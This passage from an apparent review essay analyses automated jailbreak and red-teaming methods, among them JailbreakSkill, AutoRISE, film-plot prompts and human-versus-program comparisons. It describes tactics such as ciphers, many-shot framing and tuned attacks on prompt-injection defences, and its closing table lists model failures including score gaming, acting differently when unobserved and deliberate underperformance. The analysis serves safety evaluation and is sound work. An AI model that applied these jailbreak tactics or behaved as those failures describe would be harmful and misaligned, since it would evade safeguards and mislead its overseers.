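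That decision matters again at the repair stage. The team trained Llama 3 8B to refuse 2,000 of the Medium questions, and the success rate of the Hard questions fell from 70.4% to 0.4%. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, so no person had to. But if the dog owner's question was among the 2,000, the model learned to refuse a question that most vets would be happy to answer. The researchers mixed in 7,000 ordinary instructions to limit such side effects, and the model's score on a test of general ability fell only slightly, from 7.2 to 7.0. A general test may easily miss new refusals of harmless questions, so a person still has to review the questions the program picks out for repair.

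AutoRed's questions might replace the human-written requests that other methods need. Diao and colleagues tested this with AutoDAN-Liu and with CodeChameleon, which encrypts requests, on two target models from 2023. The paper's text reports consistent improvement, but its table shows lower success rates with AutoRed's questions in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 27.6 percentage points. The two sets of requests may differ in difficulty, so these results don't show that machine-made requests are worse, but they also give no reason to think such requests are better.

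### Tactics that people collected earlier

Other researchers accept human material and look for better ways to use it. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes WildTeaming as a method that mines jailbreak tactics "in the wild", meaning from attempts people have made. Adaptive Instruction Composition draws on about 50,500 queries and 13,311 tactics from WildTeaming. Pairing every query with every tactic would give some 672 million combinations, far more than any group of people could write out. Nobody needs to write the resulting prompts, but the tactics originally came from people trying to jailbreak a chatbot.

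AutoDAN-Turbo is designed to find the tactics itself. It attacks a target, summarises what worked as a strategy in words, and stores the strategy for later attacks. The paper claims that it does this without human intervention, but that claim covers only the run. The requests still have to be supplied, and Gautam and colleagues point out that in such methods the procedure around the strategies is "fixed code authored once by the researchers".

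Two comparisons from 2026 report low success rates for AutoDAN-Turbo, but it had little chance to learn in either. Gautam and colleagues started it with a finished strategy library from its developers and allowed two rounds per request, compared with 150 in the original experiments. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, allowed 10 queries per request in the first stage of their comparison and 30 in the second. These results are some evidence of how well AutoDAN-Turbo works with few attempts per request, but very little evidence of whether it can find strategies without people.

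JailbreakSkill also keeps a growing library, which starts from human work. Wen and colleagues took 16 "skills", including role-play, translation, encoding and historical framing, from research papers, public code and websites. Each skill is a file that describes when to use a tactic and how to apply it to any request. The requests come from two existing benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench.

In the first stage, the program tries up to ten skills on each request and stops at the first success. Skills that it hasn't yet used on that category of harm come first. It ranks the others by

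*z* + 0.45 × √(log *N* / *n*),

where *z* is the skill's average score from the judge in that category, *n* is how often the program has used the skill there, and *N* is the number of attempts there with any skill. The second term is large for skills with few attempts, so one unlucky start doesn't push a useful skill to the bottom of the list for good.

This stage succeeded on 72.0% of AdvBench requests and 68.1% of HarmBench requests, averaged over eight targets, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same skills in random order, the rates were 63.9% and 60.7%, so most of the first stage's success came from tactics people had already worked out, and the program's learning added seven or eight percentage points. Variety also helped, since the best single skill in each setting solved 54.0% of requests on average, while all 16 together solved 72.6%.

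In the second stage, a language model looks for patterns in the failures, then writes new skills from scratch or by revising or combining old ones. The program tries up to 20 of these on each unsolved request. Wen and colleagues report that, for the five targets in this stage, the success rate on AdvBench was 56.7% before it and 74.2% after it. On HarmBench, the rate went up from 54.5% to 67.9%. Part of that gain comes from having 30 tries instead of 10. When TAP, which doesn't build a library, got the same increase in tries on the same targets, it gained 12.3 points on AdvBench and 11.3 on HarmBench, compared with JailbreakSkill's 17.5 and 13.4. The best evidence that the new skills helped comes from GPT-5.4, where JailbreakSkill's success rate on AdvBench rose from 13.9% to 62.5%, while TAP's rose from 19.6% to 28.5%.

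No person approves the new skills. The program keeps a skill if GPT-4o judges that it solved at least one request that had resisted all earlier attempts. This rule is lenient, because over many attempts a single mistaken success is enough to let in a useless skill. Wen and colleagues reduce this risk by counting only the judge's top score as a success. They also tested seven of the new skills on requests not used to create them. On requests from the original benchmarks, these skills succeeded 36.2% of the time on average against the models they had been developed on, so at least the most productive skills weren't the result of judge error alone.

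### What AutoRISE's $116 pays for

AutoRISE, the method of Gautam and colleagues, hands over more of the researcher's job than the other methods. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit and run software, rewrites the program that generates the attacks. After each edit, the new version runs for five minutes against the targets, and three judge models from different companies vote on the replies. The agent reads the results, including the judges' reasons, and writes down what it thinks happened. It keeps the edit if the score went up and otherwise goes back to the previous version. The score is

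*S* = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + categories + targets),

where success is the share of attempts that a majority of judges counted as harmful, and the other four terms reward prompts that differ from one another and from recent ones, and successes across many harm categories and targets.

The paper reports that the method needs "no human annotation" and its two main runs together cost $115.85 and took about 15.4 hours. The shorter run produced 579 successful prompts against four models of moderate difficulty, at about 7 cents each. The longer run produced 258 against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, at 29 cents each.

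Neither figure measures human work. The 15.4 hours are elapsed time, during which nobody needed to be present. The dollar figure estimates the cost of model calls at list prices, using GPT-4o's price for two models that had none. It covers the models that write prompts, the targets, the judges and the model that measures similarity. It omits staff time and the coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, which did the work the method is named after. If one engineer had spent 40 hours on the setup at $75 an hour, that would have cost $3,000, about 26 times the reported total.

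To set up the pipeline, the researchers chose eight harm categories, nine starting tactics and the weights in the score. They wrote several pages of instructions for the agent, with a list of ideas to try and special advice for well-defended models. They also had to change the judge, because their first version used StrongREJECT's questions and produced too many false alarms. They wrote new questions and compared both versions with 1,100 human labels from three existing datasets. Precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful, rose from 66.5% to 91.3%. The statement about annotation is true in that the team paid nobody to label replies, but it needed other people's labels to learn that the first judge was poor.

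During the run, AutoRISE meets the unattended standard more clearly than most methods. The instructions forbid the agent to ask for permission and tell it to continue until someone stops it. It also solved problems that a researcher would normally handle. In the shorter run, the success rate suddenly dropped to zero. The agent read the judges' reasons and found that the targets were writing dark fiction with nothing usable in it, so it changed its instructions to ask for practical detail. That worked because the judges and their rules were in a file that the agent couldn't edit. If it could have edited the file, loosening the rules would have raised the score with less effort.

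Gautam and colleagues also tested whether the human design limited the attacks. They ran the agent against GPT-4.1 three times. In the first run it could change only numbers, in the second it could also add and reword tactics, and in the third it could rewrite the whole program. The average success rates per attempt over the last 13 of 30 rounds were 46%, 64% and 79%, respectively. This is good evidence that a fixed, human-written procedure can limit attacks, though each condition had only one run. In the second round of the unrestricted run, the agent added five constructions based on what it had learned in the main runs, and the success rate rose from 21% to 50%. The agent limited to numbers could also use its memory of earlier runs, but only to change numbers. The agent that could add and reword tactics made its largest gain by giving the model that writes the prompts information about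 GPT-4.1's weaknesses.

In the main runs, people gave the agent nine starting tactics, and three of them produced 90% of its successes against the four easier models. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, those tactics succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, and after about 100 rounds the agent switched to two others that account for 97% of its successes there. One teaches the target a cipher, and the other puts many harmless questions and answers before the harmful question. The paper presents both as inventions, but encoding was already among the starting tactics, and Wen and colleagues list the second as a method published in 2024. The agent did research work in choosing, building and debugging these attacks, but it may well have known the ideas from its training.

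The cipher also makes the prompts hard to read. AutoRISE's score doesn't reward readability, and without human supervision the agent gave it up against GPT-5.4 in favor of attacks that succeeded. A developer who needs prompts that resemble ordinary use would have had to add that requirement to the score.

The table sets out the human inputs of the five methods.

| Method | Material from earlier human work | Choices and rules for the method |
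|---|---|---|
| AutoRed | Personas derived from web text; Llama Guard 2's definition of harm | Attacker's instructions with examples; choice of attacker and targets; expert labels for 400 entries |
| Adaptive Instruction Composition | About 50,500 queries and 13,311 tactics from WildTeaming | How to combine queries and tactics |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Test requests | Code for the attack procedure; scoring and stopping rules |
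| AutoRISE | 1,100 human labels; published tactics | Eight categories; nine starting tactics; agent's instructions; weights in the score; new judge rules |
| JailbreakSkill | 920 benchmark requests; papers, code and websites on jailbreaks | 16 starting skills; rule for accepting new ones; limits on queries |

All five have no human authors in the sense that a program writes the final prompts, and all can run unattended once someone has set them up, but none works from scratch. It is hardest to tell whether any of them takes few hours of human work, because papers usually measure efficiency by queries, the cost of model calls and elapsed time. A paper could settle this by reporting how long its researchers spent on each row of the pipeline table, including the versions that failed.

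### How much the attacker's instructions matter

Instructions that take an hour to write can influence millions of attacks. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this influence in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 manual and automated red-teaming efforts and found that the instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, examples, definitions of harm and how narrowly they named the risk. Length ranges from a single sentence for the attacker of Perez and colleagues to more than 500 words for PAIR, even though both methods are automated and would look alike on a list of features.

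The experiment used instructions from five real exercises with human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each exercise's instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest named instructions for making a particular poison. For every set, the same attacker model wrote 100 prompts, PAIR refined them against the same five open-weight targets, and the same judge scored the resulting attacks, 22,500 in all.

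The specificity of the risk description and the length and content of the instructions significantly affected the success rate. The broadest and narrowest risk descriptions did better than the middle level, and short and long instructions did better than medium ones. Instructions with examples were associated with higher success rates, and those that defined the harm with lower ones. The same patterns appeared when a frontier model served as both attacker and target.

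The researchers deliberately varied how narrowly the risk was named within each of the five texts, so that result is more reliable than those for length, examples and definitions, which were mostly already set by the original texts. With only five originals, it is hard to separate the effect of a definition from the other differences between organisations' instructions. The originals were also written for people. Instructions for attacker models usually assign a role and a goal and prescribe an output format, so their wording may matter in other ways.

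A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean a better test. A definition of harm might lower the rate by keeping the attacker away from easy targets that the developer doesn't care about. A developer who reworded the instructions to maximize the rate could end up with many failures of the wrong kind.

Two teams can therefore use the same attacker, search and target and still report different success rates because someone phrased the task differently. Feffer and colleagues conclude that "automated red-teaming does not remove humans from the loop" and that papers should publish their instructions. Some teams withhold them out of a reasonable concern about misuse, but then nobody else can tell how much of a result is due to the method. If the wording can change the results this much, a careful team will try several versions of the instructions and check the results of each, and it will have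 to do so again when it changes the attacker.

### Who knows what to look for

Instructions also limit which harms a test can find. AutoRISE's score rewards successes in all eight of its categories, but nothing in the program would lead it to report that a category was missing. AutoRed's personas spread its questions over many occupations, but a reply counts only if it fits a definition the judge already has.

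Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China, some of whom make these decisions. The group included red teamers, engineers, product managers, university researchers and one expert from another field, risk and crisis management. More than half had less than a year of red teaming experience, and their average age was 26. Ren and colleagues found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after a product's release, and that organisations lacked ways to build testing around the people who would use it. They attribute these problems more to resistance and inertia within organisations than to missing tools.

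The study included 17 people, most of them young men whom the researchers found through professional networks and personal referrals, so it can't show how common these problems are. But it does describe a kind of failure that running more attacks won't fix. A program can send a million prompts about weapons and never test how a chatbot talks to a student in distress if nobody thought to include that.

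The first test in an unfamiliar field is the hardest to automate. Ren and colleagues note that effective manual testing takes knowledge of the field and an understanding of how to probe a model for unexpected behaviour. Attacker models have become good at probing, and libraries like JailbreakSkill's let them reuse tactics from one subject in another. Knowledge of the field is harder to replace. For a chatbot that advises nurses on doses, someone has to know which wrong answers would injure a patient before anyone can write the judge's rules, and a language model that drafts those rules may share the blind spots of the model under test. Once the rules exist, they need little further work from the expert until the product or medical practice changes.

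Ren and colleagues cite earlier research that found AI projects often limit experts and field workers to collecting data and give them little say in how the system works. In a red-teaming pipeline, that would mean having a nurse label replies using categories and rules that engineers had already chosen.

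## A worked case: readable prompts built from film plots

In 2024 a small team, mostly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, began building jailbreaks out of film summaries. In July, Das, Raff and Gaur (2024) published the first version of *Human-Interpretable Adversarial Prompt Attack on Large Language Models with Situational Context*, concluding that any user could generate such attacks "with little training or effort". Das, Raff and colleagues (2024) followed in December with *Human-Readable Adversarial Prompts*, which tests the idea on more models and was revised in May 2025. The target models are all old now, so the success rates are out of date. The design is still useful to study because each prompt consists of separate parts, and a reader can ask who wrote each part, whether it makes sense and whether the attack needs it.

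### How the prompts are put together

Each prompt opens with a harmful request, the same for every film, that asks the target to write a step-by-step guide to committing the film's crime in real life. The *adversarial insertion* comes next. It is a single sentence unrelated to the request or the film. The prompt ends with the film's title and a short plot summary.

The summaries come from a public list of 1,000 top-rated films on IMDb, and in July the team used only crime films. They expected a crime plot to make the target more likely to behave badly, and famous films to have appeared in its training data. The summary also provides names and events for the target to use in its answer.

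To make the insertion, Das and colleagues started in July with a published random-search method, which repeatedly changes a suffix and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The method needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients. The team wrote their own request and agreeable opening, then ran the search against a compressed copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The search produced a string of random words and characters, which the team asked GPT-3.5 to turn into a meaningful English phrase. GPT-3.5 returned a sentence about somebody called Luci who is determined to keep using the same templates.

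The resulting prompt was disjointed, so the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase all of it for each film to make it coherent. They then adjusted any paraphrase that had lost "in real life" or an equivalent, since that phrase made the attack more effective.

### What the converted sentence could have inherited

The July paper presents its result as evidence that someone can translate a gibberish suffix into readable text without gradients. The only earlier conversion method that Das and colleagues cite used gradients. The claim is interesting only if the readable sentence keeps some of the suffix's effect on the target model, and it isn't obvious how it could. The random search selected tokens for their effect on Llama-2. GPT-3.5 was given the string but no information about that effect, and its sentence replaced most of the string with ordinary English.

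The difficulty is worse because their limitations section describes the insertion as rigid, and they warn there that any change in its wording would stop it from working. But GPT-4 did change the wording when it paraphrased the prompts. The July appendix includes paraphrased prompts for two films, with the sentence about Luci worded differently in each, and the judge gave the replies to both the highest possible rating. If the warning is correct, the insertion did not help those prompts succeed.

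The sentence may instead work through its meaning. It is about sticking to a format, and the request asks for a format, so perhaps it makes the target more likely to comply. In that case, paraphrasing the sentence would not make it less effective, and the warning about rigidity would be wrong. The December paper tested this on a small scale by removing the sentence.

### The July test on other models

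To attack more models, Das and colleagues collected 22 film prompts for which GPT-4, using published rating instructions, had given Llama-2's replies a 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. They pasted these prompts and the harmful replies into a new prompt as worked examples, added a new film request at the end, and told the target model to think step by step. They then removed examples to find the fewest that still produced a harmful reply.

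GPT-3.5, Gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B needed one example each, and Microsoft's small model phi-1.5 needed two. All four gave a reply rated 5. GPT-4 needed ten and reached only 4, which the team attributed more to length limits than to greater resistance. However, GPT-4's printed reply is rated 5 in the appendix. In the December paper, Llama-3-8B needed two examples instead of one.

The abstract describes this as "as few as 1 attempt produces an attack", but the table counts the examples inside the prompt. The July paper gives no success rate that would show how many attempts failed before one worked. The transfer test also used a prompt about only one film, *The Godfather: Part II*.

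The worked examples also make it hard to tell whether the film plot caused the success. Filling a prompt with harmful questions and compliant answers is itself a known jailbreak, which the researchers say they were following, and even one such answer shows the target what kind of reply to give. Isolating the film plot's effect would require a comparison that kept the examples but removed the film from the final request, or one that used examples unrelated to films. The July experiments include neither, so they show that the combination worked at least once on each model, but not which part of it was responsible.

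### Turning the December counts into rates

The December paper is more informative because it reports how many prompts the team tried. In its first test, 35 of 209 prompts (17%) drew a reply that the judge rated 5, and 54 (26%) drew one rated 3 or higher. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 thus raises the success rate by about half. In July the team counted a 4 as a success, so readers comparing the two papers need to check which ratings each figure includes.

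For a larger test on ten models, Das and colleagues generated many insertions instead of relying on one converted sentence. They used AdvPrompter, Paulus and colleagues' trained attacker model, but had it pick tokens by *nucleus sampling*. The program ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the smallest top group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value *p*, and draws one token from that group. If the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05 and *p* is 0.8, the program draws from the first three. This allows more variety than always taking the most likely token and still excludes the very improbable ones.

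The paper reports how many replies received each rating. Nucleus sampling has higher counts than AdvPrompter's original procedure, but it also used more prompts (285 against 240), and some of the reported improvement comes from that difference. With these numbers of prompts, the counts for two equally good methods would differ by 19%. Nucleus sampling produced 124 replies with the top rating on Gemma-7b and 56 on GPT-3.5. The original procedure would have matched those rates with 104 and 47.

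A more important comparison is with prompts that had no insertion. The team ran only 15 of these on each model, so their rates are not negligible even though their counts look small next to 285 prompts. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, based on those 15 prompts.

| Target | Top ratings with an insertion | Top ratings without one | Compatible true rates without one |
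|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 124 of 285 (44%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 27% to 79% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 of 285 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 4% to 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4 of 285 (1.4%) | 0 of 15 (0%) | 0% to 22% |

On Gemma-7b the prompts did slightly better without the insertion, and on GPT-3.5 the insertion made no difference. Of the three models, it seems to help only on Llama-3-8B, and the evidence there is very weak. If the insertion did nothing and every prompt had a 1.4% chance of success, 15 prompts would all fail about 81% of the time.

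Fifteen prompts are far too few to prove that the insertions are useless, as the wide ranges show. On GPT-3.5, the true rate without an insertion might be 5%, in which case the insertion would quadruple it, or 45%, in which case the insertion would reduce it. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference as large as the one observed on Gemma-7b, the team would have needed about 400 prompts of each kind. Even that number assumes the prompts are independent, and prompts that share a film probably succeed or fail together more often than chance would suggest.

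A better design would have taken little extra work. The team could have rerun all 285 prompts that had insertions with the insertion deleted, then compared the pairs. A third version with an arbitrary harmless sentence in the same place would have shown whether the content of the insertion matters or whether any interruption has the same effect. Each test is a single message to a target model with an automatic judge, so the extra work would mostly have been computing time.

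The December paper illustrates the effect of an insertion with two example prompts, one with the insertion and one without, but the insertion is gibberish. The pair may well show that a gibberish string can get a target to comply, which Zou and colleagues had established in 2023. It can't show that a readable sentence does the same.

### How readable the prompts are

Most of a film prompt is good English. Anyone can follow the request and the plot summary, and a perplexity filter would be unlikely to flag either. The exception is the inserted sentence, which in July was grammatical but unrelated to the text around it, like the fluent but meaningless sentence among the hard cases for readability. GPT-4's paraphrase could attach it to the request with a conjunction but couldn't make it relevant, so a reader who finds Luci in a question about Batman will wonder who she is.

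AdvPrompter's insertions did not solve this. Das and colleagues concede among their limitations that the generated insertions are "not coherent". The easily readable parts of the prompt are the request and the film summary, both written by people, so the "human-readable" in the paper's title is only partly accurate.

The prompts openly ask for instructions for a crime and specify that they should work in real life. An untrained moderator could see the problem from the first line. Das and colleagues call the prompts innocuous, which they are compared with a row of random symbols. Some models may have answered because the film made the request look like idle curiosity or a screenwriter's research. If so, developers could train a model to notice when a fictional frame surrounds a request for real instructions. The July paper never tested the request without the summary, so its results don't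 show whether this explanation is right. Testing four versions of each prompt (with and without the summary, with and without the insertion) would separate the two effects.

The claim of innocence is more plausible for the replies than for the prompts. According to the July paper, answers phrased in terms of a film may slip past a first human check. A moderation filter or a tired reviewer could mistake a list of steps about the Corleone family for a plot discussion. The film framing also makes it hard to tell whether those replies are dangerous.

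### What the judge counted as harmful

The July appendix prints several replies that received a 5. Llama-2's answer about *The Dark Knight* repeats the prompt twice, then divides the Joker's career into ten steps, including a fight with Batman, and ends with the Joker in custody, reflecting on what he has done. Somebody planning a crime would learn nothing from it. GPT-4's answer about *The Godfather: Part II* advises the reader to find a base in a high-crime city, recruit loyal people, watch for opportunities and deal with threats, and ends by warning that all this is illegal. Gemma-7b goes into more detail about robberies and removing rivals, with advice at about the level of researching the security measures and rehearsing the plan.

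These replies comply in the sense that they produce the guide the prompt asked for, but it is unclear whether they would help anyone. This is partly because the request doesn't name a crime, so the target can satisfy it with whatever the film suggests, and nobody can check the answer against what a real offender would need to know. Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT from requests with checkable answers for this reason.

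A violent plot may also mislead a judge. The reply will mention bombs or murder because the film does, even if it gives no useful advice, and a judge that reacts to such words, as OpenAI's moderation filter did, will rate it too high. The replies that GPT-4 rated 5 suggest it may have done the same, though this is hard to confirm from the outside.

For the December paper, ten students rated 80 replies, often lower than the model had. The table above counts only replies rated 5, so a reply lowered to 4 would no longer count, and the true rates are probably lower than those shown. The panel was small and students aren't experts on crime, but their lower ratings seem justified by the printed replies.

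The judge's overrating affects the comparison between prompts with and without an insertion less. If it overrates both kinds of reply equally, both rates are too high, but neither gains an advantage. Overrating would distort the comparison only if insertions also changed the style of the replies in a way that raises or lowers the judge's scores. A person could settle the question in a day by reading the 11 top-rated replies to prompts without insertions on Gemma-7b and GPT-3.5, plus a few dozen of the others.

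### What people chose, wrote and selected

In their ethics statement, Das and colleagues write that the attacks "did not require other humans' involvement". They needed no annotators or test subjects in July, but they contributed considerably to the prompts.

| Element | What people did | What programs did |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Wrote it, and restored "in real life" where a paraphrase had lost it | GPT-4 reworded it for each film |
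| Film summary | Wrote the original summaries for IMDb; chose the crime genre; wrote the phrases that introduce title and plot | Filled in title and summary from the list; GPT-4 reworded the result |
| Insertion | Chose the search method, the wanted opening and the place in the prompt | Random search and GPT-3.5 produced the July sentence; AdvPrompter produced the later ones |
| Worked examples | Decided to keep only prompts with the top rating; wrote the instructions around them | The judge's ratings picked out 22 |
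| Replies | Removed most of the repeated examples from two models' output before judging | GPT-4 rated what was left |

The last row is a small curation step that a summary of the method could easily omit. Gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B tended to copy the worked examples into their answers, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. Those examples contained harmful text that Llama-2 had written, so an uncleaned reply might have received a 5 for copied text. Cleaning the replies was right, but it required somebody to notice the copying first.

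Most of this work is done only once. Once the template exists, another crime film yields another prompt with almost no extra labour, which is a strength of the design. The July paper suggests extending it to other subjects, such as health and crises, for which someone would have to write a new request and choose suitable stories. But every prompt built from the template uses the same tactic, so even with two hundred prompts about two hundred films, a target that has learned to recognise the tactic will probably refuse nearly all of them.

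The method does not meet the standard of *no human authors*, because people wrote the request and the plots. It may well meet the standard of *few hours*, but there is no record of how long the researchers worked or how many designs they discarded. The July experiments used about 500 hours of GPU time, which measures computation rather than human work.

### The best case for the film prompts

Das and colleagues could fairly reply that their main concern was how little an attacker needs, and the insertion's lack of effect supports that point. Producing the insertion was the only technical step, and it took a search on an open model's probabilities in July and a trained attacker model in December. If the prompts work just as well without it, an attacker can write one request, paste in a plot summary from the internet and send it to a chatbot. According to the judge, GPT-3.5 gave a harmful answer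 to such a prompt one time in five and Gemma-7b about half the time. The attacker needs no access to the weights, and the prompt contains no gibberish for a filter to catch. Even if the students' stricter view cut those rates in half, a provider in 2024 would have wanted to know about the attack.

This defence supports the warning but weakens the case for the method. An attack that consists of a hand-written request and a plot summary is a manual jailbreak with a slot for the film's name, much like the role-play templates that users were already sharing. Language models contributed paraphrases, which may have helped, and insertions, which have not been shown to help. The two papers are reasonably good evidence that readable prompts could get some models of that time to comply. They are much weaker evidence that a program can turn gibberish into readable text that still works, since the people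 who designed the template still did most of the work of writing an effective, coherent prompt.

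## People and automated attackers on the same task

The film prompts came from people and programs working together. Researchers have also compared the two on the same task to find out whether programs can replace human attackers, and their results disagree. People were well ahead in a test from 2024, while OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its attacker model succeeded more than six times as often as people did. Attacker models improved a great deal between the two tests, but the test conditions also favoured different sides.

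### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, the only difference is who writes the attacks. Six conditions have to match.

| Condition | What has to match | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The model, its version and its defences | One side attacks a weaker model |
| Goals | The harmful requests or forbidden actions | One side skips the hard ones |
| Access | What attackers can see and send, including the number of turns | One side gets hints or options that the other lacks |
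| Tries | The number of attempts, and whether failed drafts count | The side with more tries looks more skilled |
| Time | Working hours, or the money spent | One side gives up early |
| Judge | The rules for success and how strictly reviewers apply them | Judge errors look like skill |

A test usually can't give people and programs both the same number of attempts and the same amount of time. If a person needs two minutes to write a prompt and a program needs two seconds, the person makes 30 attempts in an hour and the program makes 1,800. If each gets 30 attempts, the program finishes in one minute. Comparing them on equal attempts shows which writes better prompts. For a developer about to release a model, a comparison on equal time matters more, because it shows which finds more failures before a deadline.

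The result also depends on who takes part. A few skilled attackers often account for most of the successes, as they did among Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022, so the average participant may do much worse than the experts a developer would hire.

### Human conversations against single messages

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that people were much more successful than automated attackers. The team, mostly at Scale AI, tested four defended versions of Llama-3-8B on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. These models are old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. Most of the human attackers had already tested at least three frontier models before those models were released. Each attacker had up to 30 minutes per request to get a harmful answer through conversation. If the first person only partly succeeded,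 a second started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success.

Li and colleagues compared people with six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR. They counted the automated side as successful on a request if any of the six attacks worked, but people's success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher on three of the four defences. On the fourth, a closed system called CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. CYGNET's own paper reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but Li and colleagues did not rerun them and warn against a direct comparison.

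Two of the six automated attacks had an advantage because they used the target's weights, while people had only a chat window. But the automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, while people could send as many as they liked, and 91.62% of people's successful jailbreaks on these requests took more than one. The 537 successful conversations that the team published contain 2,912 prompts, an average of more than five each. One tactic depended entirely on leading the target towards the harmful request over several turns.

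The study therefore compares conversations with single messages as much as it compares people with programs. Testing a program that holds conversations, or limiting people to one message, would have separated the two effects. Li and colleagues suggest the latter as future work. They left out Crescendo, an automated attack closer to their own setting, because its code was not yet available.

The automated attacks also ran with default settings, whereas a person adjusts to each defence while talking to the target. Scale AI sells human red teaming, so it had a commercial interest in finding that developers need it.

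CYGNET withstood automated attacks better than another defence, RR, but people broke CYGNET more often than RR. A developer who had relied on automated tests to choose between them would have picked the one that was weaker against people.

Experience with jailbreaks was less useful in an unfamiliar subject. In a second test, the target had been trained to forget hazardous biological knowledge, and human attackers tried to recover it using 43 questions. They had no technical training in biosecurity and found the 30-minute limit too short, so Li and colleagues removed it and ended the test after 240 hours in total, more than five hours per question. The human attackers still recovered answers to 11 more questions than the six automated attacks combined, but their success rate was lower than on any of the HarmBench defences.

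### Automated attacks tuned to the defence

A year later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much default settings can understate the strength of an automated attack. Researchers usually test their own defences against a fixed list of old attacks or a standard program that isn't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead chose and tuned an attack for each of 12 published defences. In all of these attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the target's replies and uses the most promising prompts to improve the next proposals. A program can do this with gradients, reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search, and a person does much the same by trial and error.

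The attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 defences were near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the defences was Circuit Breakers, which Li and colleagues had tested as RR. People's lead in 2024 was therefore probably due in part to weak automated attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and programs attacked two defences against prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while an evolutionary search succeeded against both defences more than 95% of the time. Participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

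The participants and the program each clearly broke both defences, but these figures don't show which did better. The program's result is a success rate, while the participants' 265 successes are a count that could come from 300 attempts or 30,000. The paper reports that people succeeded in every scenario, but a crowd of 500 has a good chance of including someone who succeeds. The study wasn't designed to rank people against programs, and the paper warns that even its rates for different defences may not be comparable.

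The automated attacks also needed expert help. The researchers picked the method they expected to work on each defence and checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it wasn't exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They still called human red teamers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, and said existing automated attacks were slow, expensive and needed a lot of tuning.

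### Crucible: people with scripts against people without

The largest dataset in favour of automation comes from Crucible, a public website run by the security company Dreadnode, where users try to make a language model reveal a hidden string called a flag. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. The data run from February 2024 to March 2025, so most of the targets are now old.

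Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of user-challenge pairs and manual ones in 47.6%. A user who solved a challenge after 600 failures counts as one success, and only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. The measure of success is better than in most red-teaming studies, because the website could check whether a user had found the flag and nobody had to decide how harmful a reply was.

Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0, a ratio of about sixty to one. Because of this difference, the comparison can't show that programs write better prompts, but it shows what a user can gain by continuing long after most people would have stopped. In one automated session, the target revealed the flag on the 614th request.

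Users also chose whether to automate, and only about one in twenty did. Someone who writes a script for a puzzle is probably more skilled and more determined than the average visitor, while the manual group includes people who tried a few prompts and left, so differences between the users could explain much of the gap. Mulla and colleagues point out that users are more likely to automate when a challenge has resisted them, which would normally make automation look worse because it would be used on harder challenges. The results for each challenge suggest that this had little effect overall. If manual users had spread over the 30 challenges in the same proportions as automated ones, their success rate would have been about 48%, almost exactly their actual rate.

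The label "automated" is uncertain because the researchers inferred it from the number and timing of requests and from the verdicts of two language models. They acknowledge that they probably mislabelled some manual sessions. In 187 of the 347 pairs counted as automated, the user had worked both by hand and with a script. These mixed approaches succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. Users may have turned to scripts only after failing by hand, which would lower the mixed rate even if human involvement did no harm.

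People who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for successful automated attacks. The ratio is nearly eight, although the paper gives it as 5.2. Easy challenges account for at least part of the difference, since people don't need a script for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes. The times for individual challenges are less reliable. For one called popcorn, the text reports that automated solutions took half as long as manual ones, but the table shows no manual solutions.

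Dreadnode has a commercial interest in automated red teaming, and the paper recommends more of it. But the paper's data cover human attackers who decided whether to automate and, if they did, usually chose what the script would try.

### The same number of queries

In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave three AI safety experts and several automated methods the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Their own program uses a language model to expand a set of seed prompts, alters the results and keeps the variants that score well or add variety. The table shows how many distinct failures each side found.

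| Kind of failure | Experts | AdvPrompter | New program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting a stated score without doing the task | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Hiding aims, or acting differently when unobserved | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Disclosing or inventing private data | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 1 | 3 | 6 |
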